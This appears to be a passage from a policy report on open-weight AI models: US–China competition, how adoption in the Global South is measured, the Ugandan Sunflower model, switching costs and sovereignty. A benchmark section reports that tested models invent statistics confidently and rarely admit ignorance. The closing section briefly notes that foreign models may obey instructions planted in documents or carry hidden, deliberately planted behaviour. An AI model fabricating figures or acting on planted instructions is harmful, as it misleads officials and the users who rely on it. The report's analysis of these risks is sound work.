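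Stout supports open-weight models but does not concede Ball's argument. He points out that private companies often supply public goods, and that Linux, a free operating system, became the basis of Android and much of the cloud industry. Companies gave away one layer and made money from the others. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026), which does not mention Ball, also uses Linux and Android as precedents. It lists ways to earn money from open models, such as hosting them, adapting them for customers and selling agents built on them. It also acknowledges that investors have put far less money into companies that focus on open models than into OpenAI and Anthropic, which is what Ball's argument would predict.

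Linux is a weak precedent for training large models. Programmers can improve an operating system a little at a time and add each improvement to the shared version. A large model needs a large upfront investment before there is anything to share, and Moonshot's founder says that publishing it brings no improvements back. Some supporters of open-source AI recognise this problem. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) argues that models, unlike ordinary software, need expensive computing, further training and oversight before people can use them, and that governments should help provide these. The paper calls for public infrastructure to complement open-source AI, not for a state monopoly. Switzerland and South Korea already fund national models without driving private ones out.

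Stout thinks a more plausible case against Chinese open models would be a trade complaint that a state-backed rival is giving away its product to ruin American companies. He doubts this too, because a company that sells below cost normally has to raise prices later to recover its losses, and it is hard to see how a laboratory could do so after giving its models away. That is true of models already published, but a laboratory can keep its next model closed or charge more for it, as Moonshot did with K3. However, one company's price rise is not evidence of a plan to destroy competitors.

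### Who releases American open models?

In July 2026 Lambert ranked eight AI laboratories by their best model. Five were American, and none of them had published that model's weights. Two of the three Chinese laboratories, Moonshot and Zhipu, had done so or promised to.

The supply of American open-weight models has improved since then. The start-up Thinking Machines had released Inkling on 15 July, with 975 billion parameters and a licence that allows commercial use, according to Tunguz. Lambert judged it strong but not in the same class as K3. Meta followed in October with Muse Spark Open. By early December Amazon's Ergo was the best American open-weight model, though it still trailed Kimi K3.1 Pro. Nvidia's Nemotron models and Ai2's OLMo are other American options.

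Private companies have therefore paid for strong open models without waiting for the state. Amazon can earn the money back by renting out servers and Nvidia by selling chips, just as Alibaba does through cloud computing, while Thinking Machines relies on investors. But a company that uses a free model to sell something else only needs the model to be good enough to attract customers. Lambert suggests that catching up is also cheaper than inventing the next approach. If so, today's open models depend partly on advances by closed laboratories, and a large fall in those laboratories' investment would eventually slow progress on open models too.

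OpenAI and Anthropic mainly sell access to their models and have no comparable product to sell alongside a free one. If they published their best weights, any cloud company could offer the same models for less. Both were preparing in July to sell shares to the public, so they also had to show investors that they could make money. Amodei's safety concern is another reason to keep the weights closed, since Anthropic can update or withdraw a closed model but not a published one.

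Google has a large cloud business and could probably afford to give away its best model, but it keeps Gemini closed and publishes the smaller Gemma models. Having something else to sell is evidently not always enough to make a company publish its best model. The Action Plan lets companies decide whether to publish. The exemption from government testing makes publishing somewhat more attractive, but it saves a developer a few weeks' delay, a small gain for a company that would be giving away its main source of income.

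## How widely are open-weight models used in the Global South?

China and the United States both want developing countries to build on their models, but nobody has a reliable count of how many people, companies or governments in those countries do. The best data come from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and show Chinese open-weight models overtaking American ones worldwide. But these data usually record where a model's developer is headquartered, not where its users live. Evidence from the Global South comes mainly from individual projects and from estimates of AI use that don't separate open-weight models from closed ones.

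### What each measure counts

| Measure | What counts as one | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads | One fetch of a model's files from a site such as Hugging Face | Copies people make afterwards, and all use through an API |
| Derivatives | One modified model that somebody uploads | Modified models that stay private, and whether anyone uses the public ones |
| API tokens | One token that a host processes | Models running on the user's own machines |
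| App users | One person or account using a chatbot | Other services that run on the same model |
| Surveys | One person who reports using AI | Often which model it was and who ran it |
| Scientific papers | One paper whose authors report using a model | Use outside research |

Raw download counts can be a poor measure of how many people use a model. Suppose a start-up in Nairobi has a program that downloads a fresh copy of Qwen whenever an engineer tests a change. At 40 tests a day, it would generate about 1,200 downloads a month. If a health ministry in the same city downloaded Qwen once, copied it to 20 hospital servers and let 5,000 nurses use it, that would add only one download. Counting each downloader at most once a day would reduce the start-up's monthly total to about 30, but the ministry would still count as one.

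Neither total includes a nurse who uses the DeepSeek app on her own phone. The app runs on DeepSeek's servers, so growth in its users shows demand for a free chatbot but does not measure how many organisations run the model themselves.

### Downloads by country of developer

Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, used Hugging Face's own logs to remove many repeat downloads. They counted one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads in total. This left 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads between June 2020 and August 2025. They also excluded downloads of models more than a year old from their country shares, because outdated programs keep fetching old models without really using them.

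In the year to August 2025, Chinese developers' models received 17.1% of downloads and American developers' models 15.8%, putting China ahead for the first time. Indian developers had 3.4%, the most of any developing country apart from China. But 57.6% of downloads went to models from individuals and online groups that the study did not assign to any country, many of whom repackage other people's work. If an enthusiast compresses a Qwen model to fit on a laptop, everyone who downloads that copy is using Alibaba's model, but the study counts those downloads under the enthusiast's name.

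China leads under both rules, by about one percentage point in the paper and by sixteen in The Decoder's *China wins the open model race*, which reports 44.2% for China and 27.9% for the United States from the same project. Individuals' share is 13.9% in The Decoder's version, compared with 33.8% in the paper, probably because that version credits modified models to the developer of the original. It also seems to include repeat downloads, since it gives China alone 2.7 billion, more than the paper counts for the whole world over five years.

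In the study's sample of popular models, those that generate text, as chatbots do, received only about a fifth of downloads in 2025. The others mostly made images, processed speech, or sorted and compared texts and pictures. The median downloaded model had 406 million parameters, tiny compared with Kimi K3.

China's lead is larger in newer counts. Hugging Face (2026) reported in March that Chinese models had accounted for 41% of downloads over the past year. In its summer report, it counted 2.045 billion downloads of Qwen so far in 2026, according to TNW's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model*. Google had 418 million and Meta 227 million (Fortune, 2026). Alibaba claimed more than 3 billion for Qwen. The company also distributes models through its own site, ModelScope, which might explain part of the difference.

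Even Hugging Face's lower figure for Qwen is hard to compare with the earlier study. Taken at face value, it would mean that this one family of models had nearly as many downloads in seven months as all models together had in five years. Use has grown, but automated repeat downloads probably explain much of the jump. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a machine-written summary of the summer report, gives 1.55 billion downloads in the same seven months for all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small, old model that programs use to compare the meaning of texts. That is more than twice the total for Google and Meta combined, though few people outside the industry have heard of the model.

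A model can also originate in a different country from the developer that releases it. Wallstreetcn's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, another account of the summer report, says that most American open models above 100 billion parameters released in the seven months it covers were modified or converted versions of Chinese models. A university in Ghana that downloads an American company's model could therefore be using one built from Chinese weights.

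According to the March report, people mostly use models developed in their own region. Users in China may therefore account for a good part of the downloads of Chinese models. If so, a rising Chinese share of downloads does not by itself show that Chinese models are spreading in Africa or Latin America.

### Derivatives

Making a derivative usually takes more effort than downloading a model, so derivatives are a better sign that people want to build on a model. The summer report counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen and 82,506 of Google's models. Constellation Research quotes the report's figure of roughly 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day. By late November the Qwen total had passed 170,000, according to Ifeng's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), which fits that rate fairly well.

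Alibaba claims that Qwen has more than 300,000 derivatives. In March, Hugging Face counted about 113,000, or more than 200,000 if it included every model whose uploader had tagged it with Qwen's name. Different definitions probably explain some of the gap between Alibaba's figure and other counts.

Many derivatives are only copies in another format. After Qwen and Google, the third-largest source in the summer report is Unsloth, an account that publishes compressed models and models prepared for fine-tuning. The AI Wire reports 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF, a format for running models on ordinary computers. If the total includes all of these conversions, they account for nearly a fifth of it. They help people run models on cheap laptops, but conversion doesn't train the model in a new language or task.

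AI agents created about one in seven new repositories (folders that hold a model, a dataset or an application) on Hugging Face in September 2026, according to Ifeng. A derivative therefore no longer always means that a person decided to build something.

Munga cites the number of Qwen derivatives as evidence that developers worldwide, especially in Africa and the rest of the Global South, are moving from closed American models to Chinese open-weight ones. The number does not support this claim because it does not show where the developers of those derivatives live. Her examples are better evidence, such as the Ugandan language model Sunflower, whose developer built it on Qwen and then used Google's Gemma for newer work. Such cases show that African developers use open-weight models and choose them for practical reasons such as cost, but they do not show how many developers do so.

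### API traffic

Token counts from companies that run models for customers reflect real use more closely than download counts do. Long's *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国* reported in July 2026 that the six most popular models on OpenRouter all came from Chinese companies, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 in seventh place. In June, open models handled almost a third of the AI requests on Vercel, a platform for building web applications.

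OpenRouter's ranking is biased in at least two ways. Longpre and colleagues decided against using its data because its customers and choice of models are limited and it attracts traffic for models that lack an API elsewhere. A developer who wants Claude, for example, can go straight to Anthropic and never appear in the ranking. This probably makes Chinese models look more popular than they are. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market* points out that OpenRouter also misses small models running on people's own machines. This makes open-weight models as a whole look less popular than they are.

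Estimates of open models' share of the whole market also differ. Mozilla says they account for roughly a third of AI use and 4% of revenue. Longpre and colleagues cite research by Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue that puts the figures at 20% of use and 5% of revenue. The revenue share is low in both estimates, partly because open models are cheap and partly because people who run a model themselves don't pay its developer per token.

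None of these figures measures how much of the traffic comes from developing countries. TNW reports that Alibaba sells access to its models through its cloud in Southeast Asia and Africa. This could be an important way for companies without their own servers to use the models, but Hugging Face doesn't record this traffic.

### Scientific papers

Papers show what people did with a model, though they appear months after the work they describe. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million articles for the names of language models. Software then classified each match, based on the surrounding text, by whether the name referred to a model and whether the authors had used that model or only mentioned it. Another filter removed disclosures that authors had used AI for chores such as editing. This left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026 that used a language model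 for research.

Dunivin looks separately at papers that used only one family of models, because a paper that compares ten models is little evidence of which ones its authors prefer. In the first half of 2026, 44% of these single-family papers used an open-weight family. Of those, 61% used a Chinese one, mostly Qwen, so Chinese open-weight models appeared in about 27% of all single-family papers. The share using OpenAI's GPT models was also 44%, down from 81% in 2023.

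Researchers in China account for much of the Chinese models' share. After adjusting for publication date and field, Dunivin estimates that 37.1% of papers from Chinese institutions used a Chinese open-weight model in 2026. For papers with no visible link to China, the figure was 9.2%, up from 0.3% in 2023. Another 18.5% of these papers used an open-weight model from a different country in 2026.

These estimates are rough because about 60% of the 2026 papers that used only Qwen lacked a usable affiliation for their first and last authors. The study also puts Brazil, India and Nigeria in the same "no China link" group as the United States and Germany, so it cannot show whether researchers in poorer countries choose differently from those in rich ones.

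Hugging Face's November report found even stronger use of open models at three leading AI conferences, where, according to Ifeng, papers using only open-weight models outnumbered those using only closed ones by three to one. AI researchers often need the weights because they study how models work internally. A ministry that wants help drafting letters has less need for them, so conference papers are a poor guide to what governments will choose.

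### Evidence from the Global South

The broadest figures on the Global South cover all AI tools, not just open-weight models. Microsoft's AI Economy Institute estimates that 24.7% of working-age people in the Global North use AI tools, compared with 14.1% in the Global South. Use grew almost twice as fast in the North, so the gap was widening even though people everywhere could download free models.

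According to the World Bank, middle-income countries accounted for more than 40% of ChatGPT's traffic in April 2025, with Brazil, India, Indonesia and Vietnam among the top users. Low-income countries accounted for less than 1%. These figures are better evidence of AI use in developing countries than any of the download figures, but they cover a closed American product, not open-weight models. The gap between middle-income and low-income countries also suggests that "the Global South" is too broad a category for this question.

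Digital Watch's *Global AI adoption reaches record levels in 2025* says that "open-source platforms such as DeepSeek" are expanding access in markets including Africa and Iran by lowering financial and technical barriers. DeepSeek's free app lowers these barriers, but policymakers who count its users as users of open-weight models would overestimate how much control those countries have gained.

Developer surveys could fill some of the gaps by recording which models people use and how they run them. Mozilla's first global survey had more than 950 respondents and found the highest adoption of open-source AI in China and East Asia, at 89%. A sample of this size provides little information about most individual countries. If the respondents were spread evenly across 50 countries, each country would have about 19, far too few to estimate adoption in Kenya or Peru.

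Field research explains more about why people do or don't use AI. *Closing the Adoption Gap*, a July 2026 New America study by Kapur and Rosenberg, uses interviews, surveys and case studies from the Global South to study the gap between what AI can do and what people use it for. The gap is especially wide in these countries, where organisations have few resources, the state has limited capacity and institutions are fragile. It examines how organisations can fit AI into their existing work routines and social structures, instead of starting from what the newest model can do.

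Trisha Ray of the Atlantic Council writes that more technology will not turn a promising demonstration into a lasting system. She lists what is missing, including procurement, staff training, usable data, evaluation and a plan for when something goes wrong. The World Bank lists connectivity, computing power, skills and "context", meaning local data, models and applications.

Published weights provide only part of what a government needs to deploy an AI system. A health ministry, for example, might want an assistant that answers nurses' questions in two local languages. With an open-weight model, its engineers could fine-tune for those languages without asking the developer, which is an advantage if commercial models handle them badly. The ministry would still need up-to-date clinical guidelines in a form the model can use, doctors to check the answers, and nurses with working devices and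 time to learn the system. Even Poland's mObywatel team struggled to find good documents.

This is a reason to doubt that open release alone will close the gap between North and South. Open weights can still matter, because a few good derivatives can serve many users who never download a model. If one company in Kampala builds a reliable health assistant on an open-weight model and 500 clinics use it through a phone app, Hugging Face may record a single derivative, or none if the company keeps its version private.

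### Use by governments

Government users are even harder to count than developers. A ministry that runs a model on its own servers might download it only once, or not at all if a contractor delivers the machine with the model already installed, as many suppliers did in China. If the ministry fine-tunes the model on confidential files, it has good reason not to publish the fine-tuned version. Its tokens also never pass through a commercial host. Outsiders are therefore least likely to notice self-hosting, the arrangement that gives a government the most control.

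The public record of open-weight model use in the Global South consists of scattered cases. Cameroon tested a small model on a mainframe, which suggests but does not prove that the model has open weights, and a test does not show regular use. Governments across Southeast Asia could use Singapore's SEA-LION, but the evidence of adoption is about developers. Singapore is much richer than most of its neighbours, so its choices are weak evidence of theirs.

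China has by far the most reported public-sector installations, but their number proved a poor measure of use. Similar announcements from other developing countries would deserve the same caution.

Developers in some developing countries build on open-weight models, and a few governments have begun to test or sponsor them. This evidence does not support claims that governments across the Global South have adopted them widely, because the large numbers cited for such claims are counts of downloads and derivative models worldwide. A government could provide much better evidence by stating which model each public service runs on and how many people use it, as Poland has done for its assistant.

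## Does a downloaded model make a country more independent?

A country that downloads a model can keep it permanently and adapt it to languages that large companies neglect. It still needs chips, cloud services, money and newer models, and much of that usually comes from abroad. Its independence therefore depends largely on how easily it can change suppliers. It can often switch models cheaply, but not the hardware they run on.

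### The diffusion argument

Supporters of open weights argue that diffusion, the spread of a technology into actual use, makes a country more independent in four steps. Publishing the weights gives everyone access to a capable model. Local engineers can then adapt it to their own languages and tasks. As they do so, they gain skills and build useful services. These give the country an alternative to foreign suppliers, so it can bargain with them.

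Some Kenyan researchers are urging African governments to use Chinese open models as a foundation for homegrown systems instead of simply importing technology built elsewhere, Njaaga reports in *Kenya researchers push African ownership of Chinese AI models*.

Every step needs something that doesn't come with the weights. Reda Sadki, whose Geneva Learning Foundation runs courses for health workers, told a panel on AI in developing countries that hardware sovereignty is out of reach for most of them, but model sovereignty is still possible. He writes in *You cannot download a data centre* (2026) that you can download a model but not the data centre.

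### Electricity, chips and cloud

How much hardware a country needs depends on the size of the model. Sunbird AI, a non-profit in Kampala that builds models for African languages, publishes some very small ones. Its compressed *Sunflower-Qwen3.5-9B-bnb-4bit* takes up 7.9 gigabytes and runs on an old Nvidia chip that Google offers free through its Colab service. Another, *sunbirdtutor gemma 4 e2b*, powers an Android app that works entirely offline. A child in a Ugandan classroom can ask it a science question in Luganda and get an answer in the same language.

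For tasks that a small model can do, published weights give real access even where electricity and the internet are unreliable. The phone app is a better example of independence than work that relies on free use of Google's chips, which Google could withdraw at any time.

A larger model needs a server. A server with eight data-centre chips draws roughly 10 kilowatts at full load, or 7,200 kilowatt-hours a month. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs about $1,100, which is little compared with the price of the chips. An unreliable power supply is a bigger problem than the electricity bill. A ministry in a city with daily power cuts has to buy batteries and generators as well, or rent a server in a data centre that already has them.

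An organisation that runs a downloaded model depends on a data centre's owner if it rents computing hardware, or on whoever sells and repairs the chips if it buys its own. *Les modèles chinois bousculent les géants américains de l'IA sur le continent* (2026), a Radio France Internationale report on allAfrica, concludes that running a model in-house shifts African companies' dependence to hardware and cloud suppliers. That can still be an improvement, because the company's files stay in-house.

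### What it took to build Sunflower

Uganda has about 40 languages, and large companies' models handle most of them badly. In October 2025 Sunbird released Sunflower, a pair of models for these languages, which it built by further training Alibaba's Qwen 3. The paper *Sunflower* (Akera, Ouma and colleagues, 2025) describes the work in enough detail to show which parts were hard.

The further training needed so little computing that a country would not need its own data centre for it. Training the larger model, which has 32 billion parameters, took about eight hours on eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, or about 64 chip-hours. If renting one chip costs $4 an hour, the run cost about $256, though earlier experiments would have added to that.

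Finding text was much harder, because much of the writing and speech in Ugandan languages is not online. The team scanned textbooks and out-of-print books and digitised dictionaries. It also transcribed more than 500 hours of talk shows from a local station, Simba FM, using a speech-recognition model it had trained on ten Ugandan languages. This yielded about a billion characters, which the team trimmed to 750 million. Even if every character counted as a token, that would be one part in 48,000 of the text Alibaba used to train Qwen 3.

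This small amount of text made a large difference. The team measured translation quality with chrF, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the character sequences in a translation match those in a human one. Across 31 languages, translating to and from English, the original 32-billion-parameter Qwen averaged 0.192 and Sunflower averaged 0.400. Sunflower scored highest of all the models tested in 24 of the 31 languages. The strongest closed competitor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.408 into English and 0.301 out of it, against Sunflower's 0.435 and 0.357. Closed models have improved since then, so this lead may have shrunk.

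Sunflower did worse than OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was already more than a year old, at answering questions. It scored 41.7% on a test of general knowledge and reasoning in Luganda, Kinyarwanda and Swahili, while GPT-4o scored 64.8%. Volunteers also found that Sunflower answered questions about things that did not exist, and that it sometimes replied in a related language that had more text in its training data. A Ugandan ministry might therefore choose Sunflower to translate a leaflet and a closed model to answer questions about it.

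Translation remains weak for the least-documented languages. One of Sunbird AI's newer models covers text and speech in 69 languages. *Sunflower-Gemma4-E2B* gives its translation scores (chrF) as 0.77 for Afrikaans, 0.47 for Luganda, 0.14 for Dinka and 0.10 for Ikposo. Quality roughly follows the amount of training text, and the developers warn that a speaker should check translations in the weakest languages before anyone uses them. Open weights let Sunbird work on Dinka without waiting for a large company, but they did not provide any Dinka text to train on.

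Outside donors pay for much of the work of collecting such text. The Hewlett Foundation and IDRC, a Canadian development agency, funded Sunflower. The World Bank, with support from the Gates Foundation, is trying to bring Malawi's Chichewa into AI models (Whitehead, 2026, *World Bank and Gates Foundation Launch Initiative to Bring Chichewa Into AI*). Another programme, LINGUA Africa, has selected 26 projects covering more than 50 African languages, dialects and sign languages (Whitehead, 2026, *LINGUA Africa Funds 26 Projects Covering 50+ African Languages*). A team can use the text it collects with any model. But if donors decide which languages get funding, the country has gained less independence than it might seem from the finished model.

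### Do open models know less about poorer countries?

A model that can converse in Luganda may still have little information about Uganda. *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (Hung, 2026) tested four open-weight models in June: Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 3, one of Alibaba's Qwen 3 models and DeepSeek-V3. It asked each model for about 2,990 statistics related to AI governance, such as how many AI laws a country had passed or how many AI papers its researchers had published. It requested each figure in three different wordings, which produced 35,880 answers across the four models, and counted an answer as correct if it was within 10% of the true figure.

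The models answered correctly 27.4% of the time. They gave wrong answers with apparent confidence 71.8% of the time, and fewer than one in a thousand answers amounted to "I don't know." All four models did better on the Global South than on the Global North, although Hung had expected them to do worst on the South. They got 35.1% of answers right for African countries and 24.4% for European ones.

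This does not show that the tested models know more about Africa. The hardest questions were about the size of the AI models a country had released and the computing used to train them, and the tested models got only 1.8% of these right. Such figures exist for only about two dozen countries, most of them rich, so more of the hardest questions were about rich countries.

Hung also suggests that the 10% margin favours countries with small numbers. In his example, an answer of 40 papers counts as correct when the true figure is 44, but an answer of 12,000 counts as wrong when the true figure is 15,000. But the second answer is less accurate, since it is 20% out and the first is only 9% out. For very small numbers, a 10% margin is stricter, because only the exact figure counts as correct. Another possible reason is that some questions about poorer countries had an easy answer, such as zero for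 the number of AI laws passed.

The test therefore does not support the claim that open-weight models fail less-documented countries more often, but it does show that they invent figures for every region and almost never warn the user. Invented figures are more dangerous where officials have few published sources to check them against. Choosing a supplier by nationality would not help, since the Chinese models made things up about as often as the Western ones. A government can reduce the problem by giving the model official documents to work from, as Poland did.

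### From adaptation to bargaining power

Adapted models already support some services. Sunflower gives Ugandan farmers weather forecasts and crop advice in more than 30 languages. The same French report describes Kenyan organisations using Chinese models to digitise legal archives and automate banking and administrative work. The Ugandan government has partnered with Sunbird since 2023, according to the China Media Project, which follows Chinese media and their influence abroad. These cases support the claim that adaptation builds skills and services, but they don't show how many people rely on the services.

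Maintenance is the weak point, because a donor can pay once for a model but a service needs engineers, servers and checks every year. If the money runs out, the country still has the weights but nobody to fix the service. In the earlier hosting example, staff and security alone cost $20,000 a month, or $240,000 a year, more than 900 times the estimated price of Sunflower's main training run. Many national AI projects lack clear funding and technical expertise, according to *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance drawing on a June 2026 workshop.

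A service that lasts gives a government some bargaining power over closed suppliers. A company that sells translation to Uganda's ministries can't charge much more than it would cost the ministries to run Sunflower themselves. This bargaining power is limited to tasks that the open model does well, and it doesn't lower the price of chips.

Countries will look for other kinds of leverage to protect themselves from losing access to frontier AI. The Stanford memo lists critical minerals, cheap energy, a large market and valuable local data. Downloading a model provides none of these, although skilled engineers can make local data more valuable. The memo also warns that a country may be able to use the threat to withhold such assets only once before suppliers find alternatives. As the Social Science Research Council points out, African countries have large mineral reserves, but foreign companies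 do most of the mining. The claim that skills lead to bargaining power is therefore the weakest part of the diffusion argument for a small, poor country, though it is rather stronger for India or Brazil.

### The telecom comparison

Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, argues in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) that China's free model weights repeat the strategy that made Huawei the world's largest supplier of telecom equipment. She writes that Chinese state credit let Huawei's customers buy at prices that a Samsung executive said no profit-seeking company could match. Once their networks relied on the equipment, replacing it became very expensive. The US Congress first set aside $1.9 billion to remove Chinese equipment from rural networks. Approved costs later rose to $4.98 billion, and after six years the work is unfinished.

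American officials feared that China would use Huawei's equipment to spy. Nobody has publicly confirmed that China spied through a Huawei backdoor, and Sharma concludes that Huawei's real power came from its customers' dependence.

Ethiopia is her main example. In 2006 ZTE, a Chinese state-controlled company, offered the country $1.5 billion in state credit to build a national network, without demanding that it liberalise its economy. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years. But the government had awarded enormous contracts without competition, and the repayments stretched over a decade. The government lost so much bargaining power that it split the next contract between ZTE and Huawei to make them compete.

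Sharma compares the role of free weights to that of cheap equipment in the past. A country gets the model for free but then needs chips, cloud services and training, which Chinese companies also supply. Huawei has opened a cloud region in Egypt along with an Arabic language model, and has promised to train 150,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa and 300,000 in Pakistan. Chinese models and chips are also becoming easier to use together. In August 2025 DeepSeek released a model in a number format designed for the next generation of Chinese chips, and chips from eight Chinese companies could run its latest model on the day it came out in spring 2026.

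China has the relationships to sell such packages. It had agreements with the African Union and 52 of the continent's governments by March 2025, and Chinese engineering deals over the previous decade had exceeded $700 billion, according to *The United States, China, and AI Competition in Africa*. That total covers far more than digital technology, so it is better evidence of China's access to governments than of its share of their AI.

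Sharma also describes a "sovereign AI" system that Malaysia announced in 2025, consisting of DeepSeek's model running on Huawei's chips. The government withdrew the announcement within a day amid American pressure. To Sharma, this shows that a supposedly sovereign system can be almost entirely Chinese. She acknowledges that it also shows Washington's power over Malaysia. That seems the more important lesson, since China took nothing away from Malaysia, and anyone there could still download DeepSeek's weights and run them on other chips.

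The comparison with Ethiopia is weakest for the weights themselves. Ethiopia owed money for equipment that was already carrying its phone calls, whereas a ministry that downloads Qwen owes Alibaba nothing, and Alibaba can't take the copy back. Sharma accepts this and calls today's dependence "shallow" because a ministry can still retrain on an American model. Moving a Chinese model to American chips takes days. She therefore mainly predicts that leaving will become harder as engineers, tools and fine-tuned models accumulate around Chinese products.

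She also argues that countries depend on the next release, since a model that nobody updates falls behind. Beijing has considered limiting the release of new Chinese models, and Raschka's figures for early December 2026 give a rough idea of how that would affect other countries. A country without access to those models would have had to use the best American open-weight model, which was 84 days further behind. For most public services, that would be only a nuisance. The loss could grow over time, however, because American companies build some of their own open models from Chinese weights.

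### How hard is it to switch?

Sunbird's use of Google's Gemma for its newer work suggests that a skilled team can change models easily. Munga gives practical reasons for the change. The smaller Gemma models cost about the same to train as Qwen 3 but need less compute to run, fit on phones and can handle speech, which helps people who don't read well. According to the French report, the developers turned to a Google model for another project because Sunflower had given answers favourable to Beijing about China's political system and avoided some sensitive questions. Both kinds of reason may have played a part.

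Sunbird AI still uses Chinese models, though. Its *Sunflower-Qwen3.5-9B*, another preview release, adapts a newer Qwen model to 67 African languages. Sunbird now works with both model families and can compare them.

Sunbird can use either Qwen or Gemma because its most valuable asset, its collection of Ugandan text, works with both. The original versions of both models translated Ugandan languages badly in the 2025 tests, so Sunbird would have needed its own data whichever it chose. Gemma scored higher on chrF, a measure of translation quality (0.227 to Qwen's 0.192), while Qwen did better on another common measure.

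Other developers prefer to stay with one model family. Crane AI Labs, which makes an offline Swahili model, plans to keep Gemma at the core of its work, according to Google DeepMind's *Swahili Gemma 1B from Crane AI Labs bridges the gap*. This plan doesn't show that Crane is unable to switch. Staying saves a small team from learning new tools, but it would have more work to redo if it switched after building more with the current ones.

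Several things determine what a switch costs:

| Factor | Switching is cheaper if | Switching is more expensive if |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The agency owns its examples and can reuse them | A contractor holds them |
| Tests | The agency has its own questions and marked answers | Staff have to invent new checks for each model |
| Software | Programs send requests in a common format | Prompts and tools work well with only one model |
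| Chips | The new model runs on the machines already there | It needs different chips, or new software for them |
| Staff | Engineers have worked with several model families | They know only one supplier's tools |
| Contracts | The agency can leave without a penalty | A loan or long support contract ties it to a supplier |

Suppose a health ministry wants to move an AI assistant for nurses from Qwen to Gemma. Repeating a training run the size of Sunflower's would cost about $256. An engineer paid $8,000 a month might spend two months on the change, and nurses who took five minutes to check each of 1,000 answers would need about 83 hours. In total, the move might cost less than $20,000. Replacing the ministry's server as well could easily add another $300,000. These figures are illustrative, but they show why a free model that works best on one company's chips could tie the ministry to that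 company, even though the model itself is easy to replace.

Sadki defines sovereignty as the ability to choose, to leave and to judge. A ministry can't safely switch from Qwen to Gemma, even if switching is cheap, unless it can judge whether Gemma answers nurses' questions as well. Test questions written by local nurses cost little and stay useful each time the ministry changes supplier.

### Options for a small state

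A small state can most easily protect itself by using models from several suppliers. African companies already do this. Curacel, a Nigerian insurance platform, uses the Chinese model GLM for programming, data extraction and some customer requests, and Western models for more complex or sensitive work. A government can do the same without anyone's permission, provided its staff test more than one model.

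Mixing suppliers of hardware and investment is harder, because governments notice. Kazakhstan benefits from both American and Chinese investment but is in a "very precarious spot", according to Fortune's *'Everyone is hedging.'* (2026). Experts quoted in AsiaOne's *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026) think countries may soon have less freedom to choose between the two powers. In August Reuters saw a draft American letter telling dozens of countries they could not join a US-led AI coalition if they also signed up to China's AI framework. Qi and Yin (2026) describe the letter in *US AI take-sides push risks tech split*, published in Global Times. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper and not a neutral source, but its account of the draft comes from Reuters.

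A state doesn't have to join anything to download Qwen, so a rule like this would restrict membership more than use. But Malaysia's retreat suggests that Washington can also discourage a visible project without a formal rule. American policy is also hard to plan around. Sharma notes that Washington capped developing countries' access to computing power in January 2025 and dropped the cap by May.

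Neighbouring countries could also share costs. Many languages cross borders, so one set of recordings or tests can serve several governments, and a shared data centre would stand idle less often than a national one. Lakshmee Sharma and Munga (2026), in *South-South AI Collaboration*, saw India's AI summit in February as a chance to try out new forms of co-operation between developing countries. But countries that share a data centre must agree on who hosts it. If Kenya hosts one for East Africa, Uganda's files there are subject to Kenyan law, and Uganda still depends on a foreign supplier, though a closer one. Sharing language data and tests raises fewer of these problems and would be a sensible place to start.

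China wants to organise some of this co-operation itself. At the BRICS summit in September 2026, Xi Jinping proposed an open-source AI community for work on language models, applications and technical training, according to CKGSB Knowledge's *China’s AI push to the Global South* (2026). The training could fill a gap, but a country that trains most of its engineers this way may end up with staff who know mainly Chinese tools.

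*Beyond the U.S.-China Binary* (Dhanani, 2026) says that the growing range of technology from India and the Gulf states gives countries in the Global South new choices. A third or fourth supplier improves a buyer's position, just as a second one helped Ethiopia. But these suppliers are not fully independent either. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) concludes from the experience of India and the United Arab Emirates that complete sovereignty is unrealistic for most nations. If a Gulf data centre runs on American chips, its customers are exposed to both American export rules and the Gulf state's decisions.

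A state could also train a small model of its own. The South African start-up Vambo AI trained MORENA from scratch for 12 African languages as well as English and French, according to allAfrica's *South Africa's Vambo Ai Launches Model for African Languages* (2026). MORENA has 1.5 billion parameters, so it can't replace a large model for difficult work, but it shows that an African company can make a language model without waiting for a foreign release.

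The most ambitious option is a "third stack", the Stanford memo's term for an alternative to the American and Chinese stacks that combines open-source models with varied hardware. According to the memo, this would work only if a coalition of middle powers agreed on standards for buying and using AI, so that they could pool their purchasing power. Each member would be tempted to leave for a better deal. If ten countries agreed to buy together, for example, Washington could offer one of them cheap chips and guaranteed access to frontier models. That country would gain by accepting, but the other nine would lose some of their bargaining power. Washington is likely to make such offers, according to the memo, if it sees the coalition as a threat to American security.

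Small states would find it especially hard to refuse Washington, because they would have little to offer later if they did. Most of them will probably also want a closed frontier model for a few demanding tasks. The memo suggests that the United States could guarantee such access in return for safety commitments, but adds that many countries don't currently trust Washington as a long-term partner.

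## What risks come with running another country's model in government?

A government that runs a foreign model offline keeps its data away from the developer, but it still gets whatever the model learned in training. The model may slant its answers on political subjects, follow malicious instructions planted in a document, or write insecure code, and researchers have measured all three problems in some Chinese models. It may also contain behaviour that somebody hid on purpose. Researchers did not find any in the models they tested, but no test can rule it out. In 2026 the US government banned DeepSeek's products from civilian agencies, mostly for reasons that apply to its online service and not to weights on an agency's own machines.

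### What running offline prevents

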